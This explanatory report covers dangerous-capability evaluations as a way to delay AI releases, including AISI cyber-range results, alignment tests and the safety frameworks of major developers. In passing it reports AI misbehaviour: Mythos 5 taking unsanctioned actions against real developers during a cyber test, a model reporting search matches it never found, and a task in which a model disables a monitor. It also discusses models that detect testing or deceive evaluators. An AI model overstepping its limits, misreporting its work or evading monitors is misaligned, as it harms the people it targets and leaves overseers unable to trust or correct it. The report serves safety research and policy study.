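# Dangerous-capability evaluations and demonstrations as a way to delay the release of AI models

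## What are dangerous-capability evaluations and demonstrations, and what counts as a delay?

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as breaking into a company's network or helping a novice make a biological weapon. Developers, meaning the companies that train the most capable general AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), run these tests on their own models. Government institutes and independent research groups run them too, often before the public can use the model. Some people who worry about such harms also see the tests as a way to delay releases, because a developer that learns its new model can do something dangerous may hold it back.

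The tests exist because training produces a model's abilities without anyone designing them one at a time, and the developer finds out afterwards what the model can do. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) adds that even testing does not always establish this.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) set out an early and much-cited framework, and was written partly by staff of all three developers named above. It uses "extreme" for harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It lists nine kinds of dangerous capability. Some are plainly offensive, like hacking, manipulating people and acquiring weapons. Others would mainly help a model escape human control, such as the ability to tell whether it is being tested or is in real use. *FUSE* (2026), a later proposal for combining such tests,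 traces a line from that framework to a test suite by Google DeepMind researchers that covered hacking, self-proliferation (a model keeping copies of itself running without human help) and a model's reasoning about its own situation.

### How an evaluation works

Evaluators start with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm with the AI model and how. Whether an ability is dangerous depends on the threat model. According to *Dangerous Capability Evals* (Phuong, 2024), Google DeepMind's safety framework, its published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards, had two threat models for biological weapons in 2024, one about amateurs and one about experts. These need different tests because an AI model that walks an amateur through textbook steps may not help an expert.

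The evaluators then work out which abilities the threat requires. For self-proliferation, Phuong's team reasoned that a model would have to set up accounts and earn money to pay for its own computing, so one task they gave models was to build a product that people would pay for.

Evaluators often cannot test a harmful act safely or ethically, so they design proxy tasks, which are safer but require the same abilities. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) cautions that performance on a proxy does not always predict what happens in real situations, particularly when a person and a model work together. Barnett and Thiergart argue that failure on a proxy is evidence of safety only if doing the dangerous thing requires the ability to do the proxy task. If a model could cause the harm another way, it can fail the test and still be dangerous.

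Testers then try to draw out the most a model can do, which is called elicitation. A model that refuses a request, or that lacks the right software tools, may look incapable when it isn't. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists careful prompting, fine-tuning (a little extra training) and access to tools as ways to get past this. Phuong said that a few weeks of such work raised her team's scores by roughly a further 30%. Testers also often switch off a model's misuse filters to find out what the model could do for someone who got round them.

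An evaluation's score needs something to compare it with. Evaluators can compare it with human performance, usually the time an expert would need for the same task, or they can measure how much the model adds to a person's own ability. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute found that non-experts with AI help were almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory protocol for recreating a virus as non-experts with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

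The most important comparison for a release decision is between a model's evaluation results and a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards. These thresholds are mostly described in words. OpenAI counts a model as "Critical" in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. That definition includes no test score, so someone has to judge whether a set of results meets it. In August 2026, OpenAI said that early results for its forthcoming model Astra were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. This is a weaker claim than saying Astra had reached that level, though a developer may have reason to treat the two cases the same way.

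Some evaluators also build in a safety margin. Phuong said Google DeepMind intended its tests to trigger some time before an ability became exploitable, so that there would be time to put safeguards in place. This works only if the warning signs appear well before the danger does. Barnett and Thiergart note that nobody has a method for predicting how long that gap will be, or even whether there will be one.

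### A worked example: the 32-step network attack

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government organisation founded in 2023 to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It tests models in fields including cybersecurity, chemistry and biology.

Its early cyber tests were mostly "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model must find a string of text hidden on a vulnerable server. These are easy to grade, since the model either returns the right string or doesn't, but they are unlike a real attack. Ghanem (2025) notes in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the puzzles usually involve a handful of machines that are all visible to one another, contain few false leads, and give no credit for partial progress. An intruder in a company's network has to explore, back out of dead ends, and apply what they learn in one part of it to another.

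AISI built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of machines with security weaknesses. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the best known, "The Last Ones", as a corporate network of about 20 machines in four segments. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps that ends in full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Because the steps come in order, evaluators can record how far each attempt got, which gives a usable score even for a model that never finishes.

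In April 2026 AISI ran the range on Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's newest model. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. No model had finished the range before. The next best model, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

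AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI had received by May, finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts is a small sample, so the increase from three successes to six could be luck. But the newer version also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had never done, so a real improvement is more likely. Both versions were called Mythos Preview. A developer that tests one version of a model and releases a later one may be relying on a score that no longer applies.

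The April result was fairly narrow. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could, on its own, attack at least small and weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. AISI could not conclude the same about well-defended networks, because the test range had no human defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Scores were still climbing when the token budget ran out, so the test probably understated what the model could do with more computing. The lack of defenders and penalties has the opposite effect, and nobody knows how far the two errors cancel out.

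The range is no longer a hard test. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on a tougher network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A setup error gave them more initial access than AISI intended, which makes the result somewhat less clear. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. This network took five months to design, build and secure, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

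### Alignment tests and demonstrations

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model can do, while an alignment test measures how it tends to behave, for example whether it deceives users or exceeds its instructions. Shevlane and colleagues made this distinction in 2023 and listed resisting shutdown as one behaviour to look for. An evaluator might give a model a routine task, tell it halfway through that it is about to be shut down, and count how often it interferes with the shutdown.

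People easily confuse the two kinds of test because the same act can be evidence in either. In one of the Google DeepMind tasks that Phuong described, the model has to write an angry email containing a swear word while a monitor blocks swear words. To succeed, it must notice the monitor and disable it. This is a capability test because the evaluators wanted to know whether the model could work out how to complete the task they had set. If a model disabled a monitor during ordinary office work, that would be evidence of how it tends to behave.

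A single exercise can also produce both kinds of finding. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that AISI made 122 test attempts on two cyber ranges with seven models in July 2026. AISI's investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. AISI builds ranges to measure hacking skill. Going after real people outside the exercise, as Mythos 5 did, is misbehaviour, and a model with modest hacking skill could do it too. Developers need to respond to the two findings differently, since blocking malicious users does little about a model that oversteps on its own, and improving the model's behaviour is no reason to drop the controls on who can use it.

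A demonstration shows a specific instance of a capability or failure to convince an audience. Phuong mentioned demonstrations at Google DeepMind in which an AI agent did something other than what it had been told to do, and she hoped that such work would help people agree on what counts as dangerous. One vivid case can be enough for that, even if nobody measures how often it happens, whereas an evaluation needs repeated attempts and a basis for comparison. The two sometimes overlap. The first complete takeover of "The Last Ones" was one of ten attempts in an evaluation, and it also served as a demonstration to people who read the headline.

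### What counts as a delay

In news coverage and policy debate, "delay" refers to several different decisions. Here, "general release" means making a model available to the public or to any paying customer, and "internal deployment" means the developer's use of the model for its own work.

| Outcome | What the developer does | What can continue meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Postponed general release | Moves the public launch to a later date | Internal deployment, further training, outside testing |
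| Restricted release | Gives the model only to selected users, or blocks some of its abilities | Use by those users, internal deployment |
| Release on time with added safeguards | Launches as planned, with stronger refusals, filters or monitoring | Nearly all use |
| Cancelled release | Gives up launching that model | Internal deployment, work on a successor |
| Pause in internal deployment | Stops its own staff and systems from using the model | Training, and sales of models already on the market |
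| Pause in training | Stops a training run or puts off a scheduled one | Use and sale of finished models |

Real cases often fit more than one row. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI was delaying Astra after safety testing, which is a postponed general release. OpenAI also strengthened the model's safeguards before launch. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

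A restricted release can also widen access. The same Axios article describes a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions, which OpenAI offered to vetted cybersecurity defenders. This gave them more access than the public had without making anyone wait longer. By contrast, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview by giving it to chosen partners and not to the general public.

What the last two rows describe is easy to overlook because outsiders can't see it. A model that the public has never used may be writing code for its developer every day. Shevlane and colleagues thought that such internal uses could also need testing beforehand, and that sufficiently worrying results should be grounds for delaying or pausing training.

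A decision counts as a delay caused by testing only if the developer would have released the model sooner without the test, and nobody observes when that would have been. A launch can also slip because the product is unfinished or computing power is short, and a developer with such a problem might still prefer to cite safety. The best evidence is a firm launch date that moved after a test result, but firm dates may be scarce. Shevlane and colleagues advised developers not to promise them to customers or investors, so that developers would stay free to change their plans. This advice is sensible, but it leaves outsiders with no date to measure a delay against.

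A high score also doesn't by itself show that a developer withheld a model. When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, Willison (2026) pointed out that its cyber abilities were comparable to those of Mythos Preview, but that GPT-5.5 was already generally available, unlike Mythos Preview.

Delay caused by the time testing takes is also different from delay caused by the results. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that regulators or industry standards could set a minimum period for testing before release. Such a rule would delay a model whether or not the tests found it dangerous. A result has its own effect only if a better result would have led the developer to act differently. Even cancelling a release may keep a model's abilities from the public for only a few weeks if a successor with the same abilities is nearly ready.

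## How could a test result lead a developer to hold a model back?

### Where the idea came from

The idea of using dangerous-capability tests to slow releases took shape in late 2022. In September, Barnes, a researcher at the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), advertised jobs on a new evaluations project. She wanted to create measurements that developers could base promises on. A developer might promise that once its models reached a certain level of capability, it would not train a larger one until they also met a certain standard of behaviour.

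Two months later Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez published the first of two posts on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. They argued that many more of these researchers should work on "buying time", meaning slowing the arrival of very powerful AI. They guessed that about 20% were doing so and recommended 40–60%. One of their main examples was Barnes's project. They imagined that a company would run her tests on an advanced model, see something frightening, and delay deployment. In the best case, several companies would slow down. They added that, unlike with their other proposals, much of the benefit of tests and demonstrations might come from keeping a dangerous model out of use rather than from the extra time.

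The second post, *Ways to buy time*, describes a fictional developer called Magma, which leads the field and worries about safety. Before deploying a model, Magma contacts ARC, which tests the model and finds that it has the power to change the world, deceives people in some situations, or has learned the wrong goals. Magma delays the deployment and works with ARC to improve the model. The post treats all three findings as grounds for delay, although only the first is a dangerous capability. The example is also an easy case, because Magma asks for the test, believes the result and acts on it.

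Larsen and colleagues thought developers would slow down if their leaders were worried about catastrophe and had concrete things they could do about it. A commenter, habryka, doubted this, replying that making people more concerned about safety does little to slow them down, and that telling them how powerful AI will become often makes them want to take part in building it.

In a 2023 talk, Barnes reasoned that anyone who builds a catastrophically dangerous AI system probably either wrongly believes it is safe, or knows it is risky but feels that somebody else is about to do something dangerous anyway. A good test would correct the mistaken belief. If the test were also concrete enough for several developers to agree on how to respond to a bad result, each would have less reason to fear that the others would press ahead.

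Barnes described testing whether text-davinci-003, then one of OpenAI's most capable public models, could copy itself and survive on the internet. When asked to improve the program it was running in, the model searched a file, got a blank result, and summarized matches it had never found. Barnes said her team felt safe only because such models could not do the task.

In May 2023 Shevlane and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure. Test results go into a risk assessment, which feeds decisions about training, release, security and what to report to outsiders. Their rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if it is capable enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves. The assessors could then recommend against release or recommend changes to the release plan. The paper says that the assessments "inform (or bind)" the developer's decisions,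 which leaves open whether the developer must follow them. If the assessments only inform those decisions, the developer can still release the model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists this as one of the ways evaluation can fail, with other priorities overriding an accurate result.

In *How evals might or might not prevent catastrophic risks* (2023), Wasil, who wrote the 2022 posts with two others, described a scenario in which a test catches a deceptive model halfway through training in 2027 and the developer pauses. He then estimated the chance of each way this could fail: 25% for nobody developing useful tests, 10% for developers refusing to adopt them, 10% for weaker standards crowding them out, 18% for developers learning to pass them without fixing the problem, and 2% for the tests speeding up AI progress. Although he was hopeful about the strategy, he also gave a 20% chance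 that executives would see an alarming result and deploy anyway because a rival had a similar model or soon would. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps went well, so together they imply about a 39% chance that none of these failures happens. Wasil called the numbers wild guesses and did not justify them, so the 39% shouldn't carry much weight.

### Five ways a result could change the decision

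Most obviously, executives could learn from a test result that the model is more dangerous than they had thought. They would hold it back only if they believed the result and cared enough about the danger to act.

There is some evidence that people who build AI products overlook dangers. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) found that teams building products on AI agents were good at spotting risks tied to the product's purpose but had more trouble anticipating wider harm to society, partly because they had little guidance. These were product teams, though, and the head of a company that trains the most capable models has heard a great deal about what might go wrong. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) quotes a 2025 interview in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he expected serious or potentially serious problems with cybersecurity and biology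 in the short term. He also said that the only way to deal with AI's risks was "to ship product and learn". A test showing that a model can hack would mostly confirm what such an executive already expects, but it could still change his mind if the ability was greater or came sooner than he had expected.

Executives can also be wrong about how much their testing has covered. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a statistical method that puts an upper bound on the chance of failures that testing has not yet revealed. The bound stays valid however often the developer checks it, so the developer can keep testing until the bound falls below a chosen level. A developer that followed this rule would postpone a release because it had not tested enough, even if it had found nothing alarming. Li and colleagues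 tried the method on records of coding agents, where a typical failure is deleting an important database, so it is unclear how well it would work for rare and extreme dangers.

A result can also help safety staff who already suspect that a model is dangerous but cannot persuade colleagues who want to launch it. *Ways to buy time* expected most of the opposition to dangerous deployments to come from safety and governance teams inside developers, and a commenter replied that these teams were in a much better position to oppose them than outsiders. Evidence helps them only if the disagreement is about facts. If the launch team agrees that the model is dangerous but thinks the launch is worth it, another test won't resolve the disagreement. Safety staff also need to reach the people who decide. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that a developer could set up a testing group independent of the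 teams building the models that reports directly to the company's leaders.

Ngo (2024), in *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, argued that to be persuasive a test should be as simple as possible, so that onlookers can see its designer could not have arranged the outcome. He also thought that tests of hacking or deception match widespread fears, whereas a test of whether a model can automate AI research worries only people who already believe that AI could be catastrophic. Daniel Eth disagreed in a comment, because he thought that many people dismiss the risk as science fiction and would find it more realistic once AI was visibly doing AI research. Ngo expected demonstrations, new model releases and minor disasters to prompt more action than tests do.

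A developer can also announce before the test what it will do about a bad result. Most people find it easier to promise something they don't expect to have to do soon, and Barnes hoped to take advantage of this. She thought that any reasonable person would sign a commitment that accurately tracked the danger of catastrophe, and that the main obstacles were poor measurement and distrust of auditors. On this view, better tests would bring more promises. It seems optimistic to expect developers to keep them, because by the time the result arrives, the developer has an expensive finished model and customers who want it.

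A promise of this kind has to specify an observable result and the action that follows. Ngo argued that if nobody knows what a test should trigger, working that out is often more valuable than building the test. The measurement also has to stay reliable when a launch depends on it. Barnes's tests needed people to simulate the outside world and judge whether the model had succeeded, and she worried that an auditor's opinion of the company could affect the outcome. Developers have since written promises like these into their safety frameworks, with varying precision.

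A developer may also hold a model back because other people could learn of the test result, which could expose it to liability, damage its reputation or lead staff to leave. For example, if a developer has a report showing that its model can break into company networks and releases the model without safeguards, a later victim can argue that the developer knew of the danger. The report makes release more expensive only if the victim can obtain it, a court would hold the developer responsible, and the developer has enough money to pay.

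Guerreiro and colleagues doubt that developers bear all the harm they cause. In their model, a developer can try its product on a small group of users before deciding whether to release it to everyone. Its choices are not the best ones for society, because much of the harm falls on other people and the developer is more optimistic than they are. Guerreiro and colleagues also note that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from corporate policies. That could make a developer more careful, since it would have to pay any damages itself, but it could pay only until it ran out of money.

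In the 2023 version of their paper, Guerreiro and colleagues found that compulsory testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome for society when testing was cheap, and that neither compulsory testing nor regulatory approval was enough without liability. The 2026 version instead proposes that a regulator decide whether a product needs a limited trial, and then whether the trial's results justify a general release. The proposal changed because the right charge for harm depends on what developers privately believe about the risks, which a regulator cannot see. Relying on liability alone also gives a developer a reason not to run the test if knowing about a danger makes the developer easier to sue.

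Employees can penalize a developer much sooner than a court can. Larsen and colleagues thought that if outside audits became normal, talented researchers would not want to work for a company that refused to be audited. Researchers might also leave a company that ignored an audit's findings, if they knew the findings and could find work elsewhere.

Finally, governments and rival developers may act on a result even if the model's developer would prefer to carry on. They have to hear about the result and trust it, and a government also needs the legal power to act. Shevlane and colleagues recommended that developers report worrying results to regulators and to one another, and demonstrate to policymakers what the models can do. Larsen and colleagues imagined a developer that discovers misbehaviour in its own model, slows down and warns the others.

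A warning to other developers can backfire, however, because a model that scores highly on dangerous capabilities is usually capable in general. Shevlane and colleagues feared that a rival who saw the scores would realise it was behind and cut back on safety to catch up. They suggested that developers promptly report alignment problems to each other but say much less about capabilities. A developer might say only that a model had passed some high threshold, then give details after release.

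### The decision in numbers

A simple mathematical model helps show when a test result would change a developer's decision about release. Its figures are invented.

Suppose 5% of new models are dangerous. A test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and raises a false alarm for 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous and the test catches 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 safe models. So 135 models get a positive result, of which 40, or about 30%, are dangerous. Of the 865 models with a negative result, 10, or about 1.2%, are dangerous.

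Even after a positive result, then, the model is more likely to be safe than dangerous. Whether to delay depends on how much the developer would lose by releasing a dangerous model and how much it would lose by delaying. Suppose releasing a dangerous model would cost it $2bn through lawsuits, lost customers and so on. Delaying to add safeguards would avert 75% of that loss but cost $300m in lost sales. After a positive result, the model has about a 30% chance of being dangerous, so the delay is worth 30% × 75% × $2bn, or $444m using the unrounded probability. This is more than $300m, so the developer should delay. If releasing a dangerous model would cost it only $1bn, the delay is worth $222m and the developer should release the model, even though the test result and the danger to everyone else are the same.

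The cost of waiting matters just as much. For the developer with $2bn at stake, a delay is worth $75m if it runs no test, $17m after a negative result and $444m after a positive one. Its decisions therefore look like this:

| Cost of the delay | Without a test | After a negative result | After a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $17m | Delay | Delay | Delay |
| $17m to $75m | Delay | Release | Delay |
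| $75m to $444m | Release | Release | Delay |
| Above $444m | Release | Release | Release |

Testing holds a model back only when the delay costs between $75m and $444m. When the delay costs between $17m and $75m, a cautious developer would have waited without a test, and a negative result lets it release sooner. People who promote testing as a way to slow AI down rarely mention that it can speed up a release. When the delay costs less than $17m or more than $444m, the result doesn't change the developer's decision.

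Society may want a model held back when its developer would rather release it. Suppose a dangerous release would do $20bn of damage in total, of which the developer bears a tenth. If all of the damage is counted, a delay is worth $750m without any test and $173m after a negative result. If waiting costs society the same $300m (it might cost more, since users go without the model), society would want the developer to hold the model until a test came back negative, whereas the developer would prefer to release it unless a test came back positive. The difference matters most when nobody has run a good test, because the developer then releases a model that the public would have wanted held back.

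In the model, one way to make delay more likely is to improve the test, especially by reducing false alarms. If testers cut the false alarm rate from 10% to 2%, a positive result means a 68% chance of danger, and even the developer with only $1bn at stake should delay ($508m against $300m). If they instead raise the share of dangerous models caught from 80% to 95%, the chance of danger after a positive result rises only to 33%, and that developer still releases. Catching more dangerous models does, however, make a negative result more trustworthy. Using a single detection rate is also a simplification. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) treats the rate as varying with the level of danger being tested for.

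The developer's starting beliefs matter too. An executive who thinks only 1% of new models are dangerous should put the chance that this one is dangerous at about 7% after the same positive result. With $2bn at stake, the delay is then worth $112m to him, so he releases the model. The optimism that Guerreiro and colleagues assume can therefore lead a developer to release despite a positive result from a fairly good test, even if everyone is rational and hides nothing.

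Making the developer bear more of the harm could also lead it to delay. With these figures, it delays once it stands to lose about $1.35bn. Liability could raise its potential loss to that amount, but a company cannot lose more than it has, so it would bear only a small fraction of the damage from the very largest disasters.

Breaking a promise, losing staff or being fined for ignoring a result has an advantage over liability as a deterrent, because the developer faces these penalties as soon as it releases the model, but is liable only if an accident happens. A guaranteed penalty of $100m for releasing after a positive result would be enough to persuade the developer with $1bn at stake to wait, since it would then gain $322m by waiting. This may be the best argument for getting developers to make promises in advance.

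Delay also has to prevent a good part of the harm. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) argues that the security value of restricting a model depends on how long the restriction delays each kind of user, and it recommends that release committees collect evidence on what substitutes those users have. A restriction barely delays a criminal who can get a similar model elsewhere a week later. If such substitutes reduced the share of harm averted from 75% to 50%, the delay would be worth $296m even to the developer with $2bn at stake, slightly less than it would cost.

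Finally, a developer can lose less money by restricting a release instead of delaying it, because it still earns some money and keeps some of its customers. Suppose a restricted release costs only $100m in lost sales and prevents half of the harm. The developer with $1bn at stake, which would refuse a full delay, should accept the restriction, because after a positive result it is worth $148m. The developer with $2bn at stake should also prefer it to a full delay.

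*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this kind of restriction in much more detail for cybersecurity. Attackers need only find a flaw and write a working exploit, while defenders have to find the flaw, write a fix, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The developer chooses how many weeks to let defenders use a new model before everyone else gets it. It benefits when defenders suffer less damage, but each week of waiting has a fixed cost. A limited head start is best only within a certain range of weekly costs, and it gets shorter as the cost rises. Withholding the model from everyone does not help in the same way, because it gives defenders no advantage over attackers.

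For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues' model gives a recommended head start of 24 weeks. That number depends on a weekly cost they chose from the range where a head start makes sense, and on estimates of the AI models' abilities that GPT-5.1 made while playing five imaginary security experts. The 24 weeks also assumes that the developer cares about the defenders' losses as if they were its own. A developer that bore only a tenth of those losses would choose a shorter head start or none, because the effect would be the same as multiplying the weekly cost by ten.

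## What do developers' own rules require when a test finds a dangerous capability?

In their safety frameworks, developers promise in advance how they will respond if a test finds a dangerous capability. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

All three frameworks grew out of the if-then commitment: if a test shows that a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place before the developer releases the model or trains it further. OpenAI's framework still has roughly this form, whereas Anthropic now promises to hold back only under conditions that depend on its competitors.

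### If-then commitments

METR, a non-profit that grew out of Barnes's evaluations project, worked out an early version of the idea in 2023. As Painter (2025) describes it in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, developers identify which abilities they would be unprepared to handle safely if their models showed them today. They write these down as thresholds and attach safeguards to each.

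If a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the developer would need strong assurance that the model refuses such requests. The developer would also need enough security to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training the refusals away. If these safeguards weren't ready, the developer would have to stop advancing its models' capabilities until they were.

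Painter, METR's policy director, thinks that much of the debate about AI policy comes down to disagreement over how soon very powerful systems will arrive. People can support an if-then rule without settling that question. Someone who believes that dangerous capabilities are far off, or who finds the whole worry silly, shouldn't object to the rule, because on their view no test will trigger it. Someone who expects the danger next year gets a response the developer planned in advance.

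This is a good argument, but the rules do place some burden on sceptics. Preparing safeguards costs money before any model reaches a threshold, and tests can give false alarms. Someone at a small developer told Painter that meeting the security requirements might mean taking all 30 of its staff off their normal work. Companies also ask him which tests should represent each threshold, and whether those tests reveal any risk beyond what search engines already made possible. People who agree on a rule in principle can still disagree about these things when a test gives a worrying result.

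Painter also reports that executives tend to see the teams that build new models as the core of the business, and safety and security as a welcome extra. They hire more people to work on safeguards once a missing one could delay the next model. Painter's organisation helps companies write these policies, which gives him a stake in the claim, but the mechanism is plausible. If it works well, the safeguards are ready on time and no release is delayed, so the absence of delays is weak evidence that a framework has failed.

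By early 2025, up to 20 companies had signed a pledge, made at an international summit in Seoul, to publish a policy of this kind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features these policies share, though it notes that each policy takes its own approach.

### What the three frameworks require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical", in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical model could open new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before it deploys a High model, and for a Critical model it must have them during development too. In April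 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, so the framework required it to halt further development of any model that reached that level until it had.

An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. Much therefore depends on what these people count as "sufficiently". In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman credits the 2025 text with clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together, and with covering misbehaviour during internal deployment. But the sections on safeguards don't state how sure OpenAI has to be that they work, and Stein-Perlman concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That seems right about High models, where the executives who want the launch also judge whether the safeguards are good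 enough. The Critical rule was harder to get round, at least until OpenAI wrote a standard for it.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Its tests have alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches one of these levels. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), reaching an alert threshold leads to a response plan that internal bodies, such as the company's AGI Safety Council, review and approve. The plan may put deployment or further development on hold.

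One of these bodies must accept a safety case before the general release of a model that has reached a critical level. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended the requirement to large-scale internal deployment of models that reach its levels for automating AI research.

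Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has four thresholds. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. It crosses the second, which concerns novel weapons, if a well-funded team could use it in place of a specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit from a pool of a few hundred. The third covers AI systems with enough access and independence that they could plausibly sabotage something important, so it depends on how people use a model as well as on what the model can do. The fourth covers the automation of research, for now AI research in particular.

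None of Anthropic's four thresholds is about cyberattacks, so taking over every network in AISI's cyber ranges would not by itself mean that a model had crossed one.

For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plan and what it thinks the whole industry should do. For novel weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to get around a model's safeguards or steal its weights. Its own plan is to extend its existing "ASL-3" protections (misuse filters, access controls and security measures) to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. So by its own account, what Anthropic promises to do alone may fall short of what the danger requires.

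| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Known chemical or biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | High and Critical levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Critical levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, misalignment |
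| What crossing one forbids | Nothing by itself | High: deployment without sufficient safeguards. Critical: further development too | General release without an accepted safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes also the board and a trust | OpenAI's leaders, on the advice of an internal group | Internal councils |
| Internal deployment | Risk assessments for the most worrying models | Safeguards against misalignment for large-scale use at High in cybersecurity, wider safeguards at Critical | Safety case for large-scale use at the AI research levels |
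| Training | Delay promised in two situations involving competitors | Covered at Critical | Possible hold under a response plan |

Anthropic's fourth threshold shows how hard such thresholds are to define. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times their cost. A model also crosses it if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because AI is doing the research, and the speedup suggests further acceleration. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If the effective scale of AI systems normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold in a year of doubled progress.

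Under the July 2026 revision, Anthropic does not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but something else slows it down, so that the overall pace of progress stays constant. It reasons that the trend might well continue without accelerating. However, this rule lets a model do a very large share of the research without crossing the threshold.

Version 3.4 deals with internal deployment mainly through disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report in which it must explain why it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. The reports cover internal models that pose much greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier models. If Anthropic finds that it is already using such a model, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, so the public may not learn of the risk until the model has been in use for weeks.

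### Anthropic drops its unilateral pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used to be stricter. Under the version in force in May 2025, the company could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough from the thresholds, or if it had crossed one and the required safeguards were in place. In 2024, Anthropic described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

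Anthropic had been loosening the details of its rules for some time. In October 2024 it stopped using tests specified in advance and dropped its numerical requirements for the computing power to spend on elicitation and for the safety margin. It also admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six because the shorter interval had led to rushed testing. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before its models reached the current one. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it first released a model under ASL-3, it removed the requirement that ASL-3 security protect against sophisticated insiders.

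Some of these changes were sensible, since a rushed test is of little use. But a company's promise to follow a rule is weaker than it appears if the company can revise the rule just before it applies. In the numerical example above, a guaranteed $100m penalty for breaking a promise was enough to make one developer wait, but the penalty may be close to zero if the board can rewrite the promise first.

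Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, a complete rewrite, on 24 February. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends to the industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow those recommendations regardless of what other developers do. Its main reason is that the danger to the world depends on every developer. Anthropic argued that if a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also found fixed lists of future safeguards too rigid.

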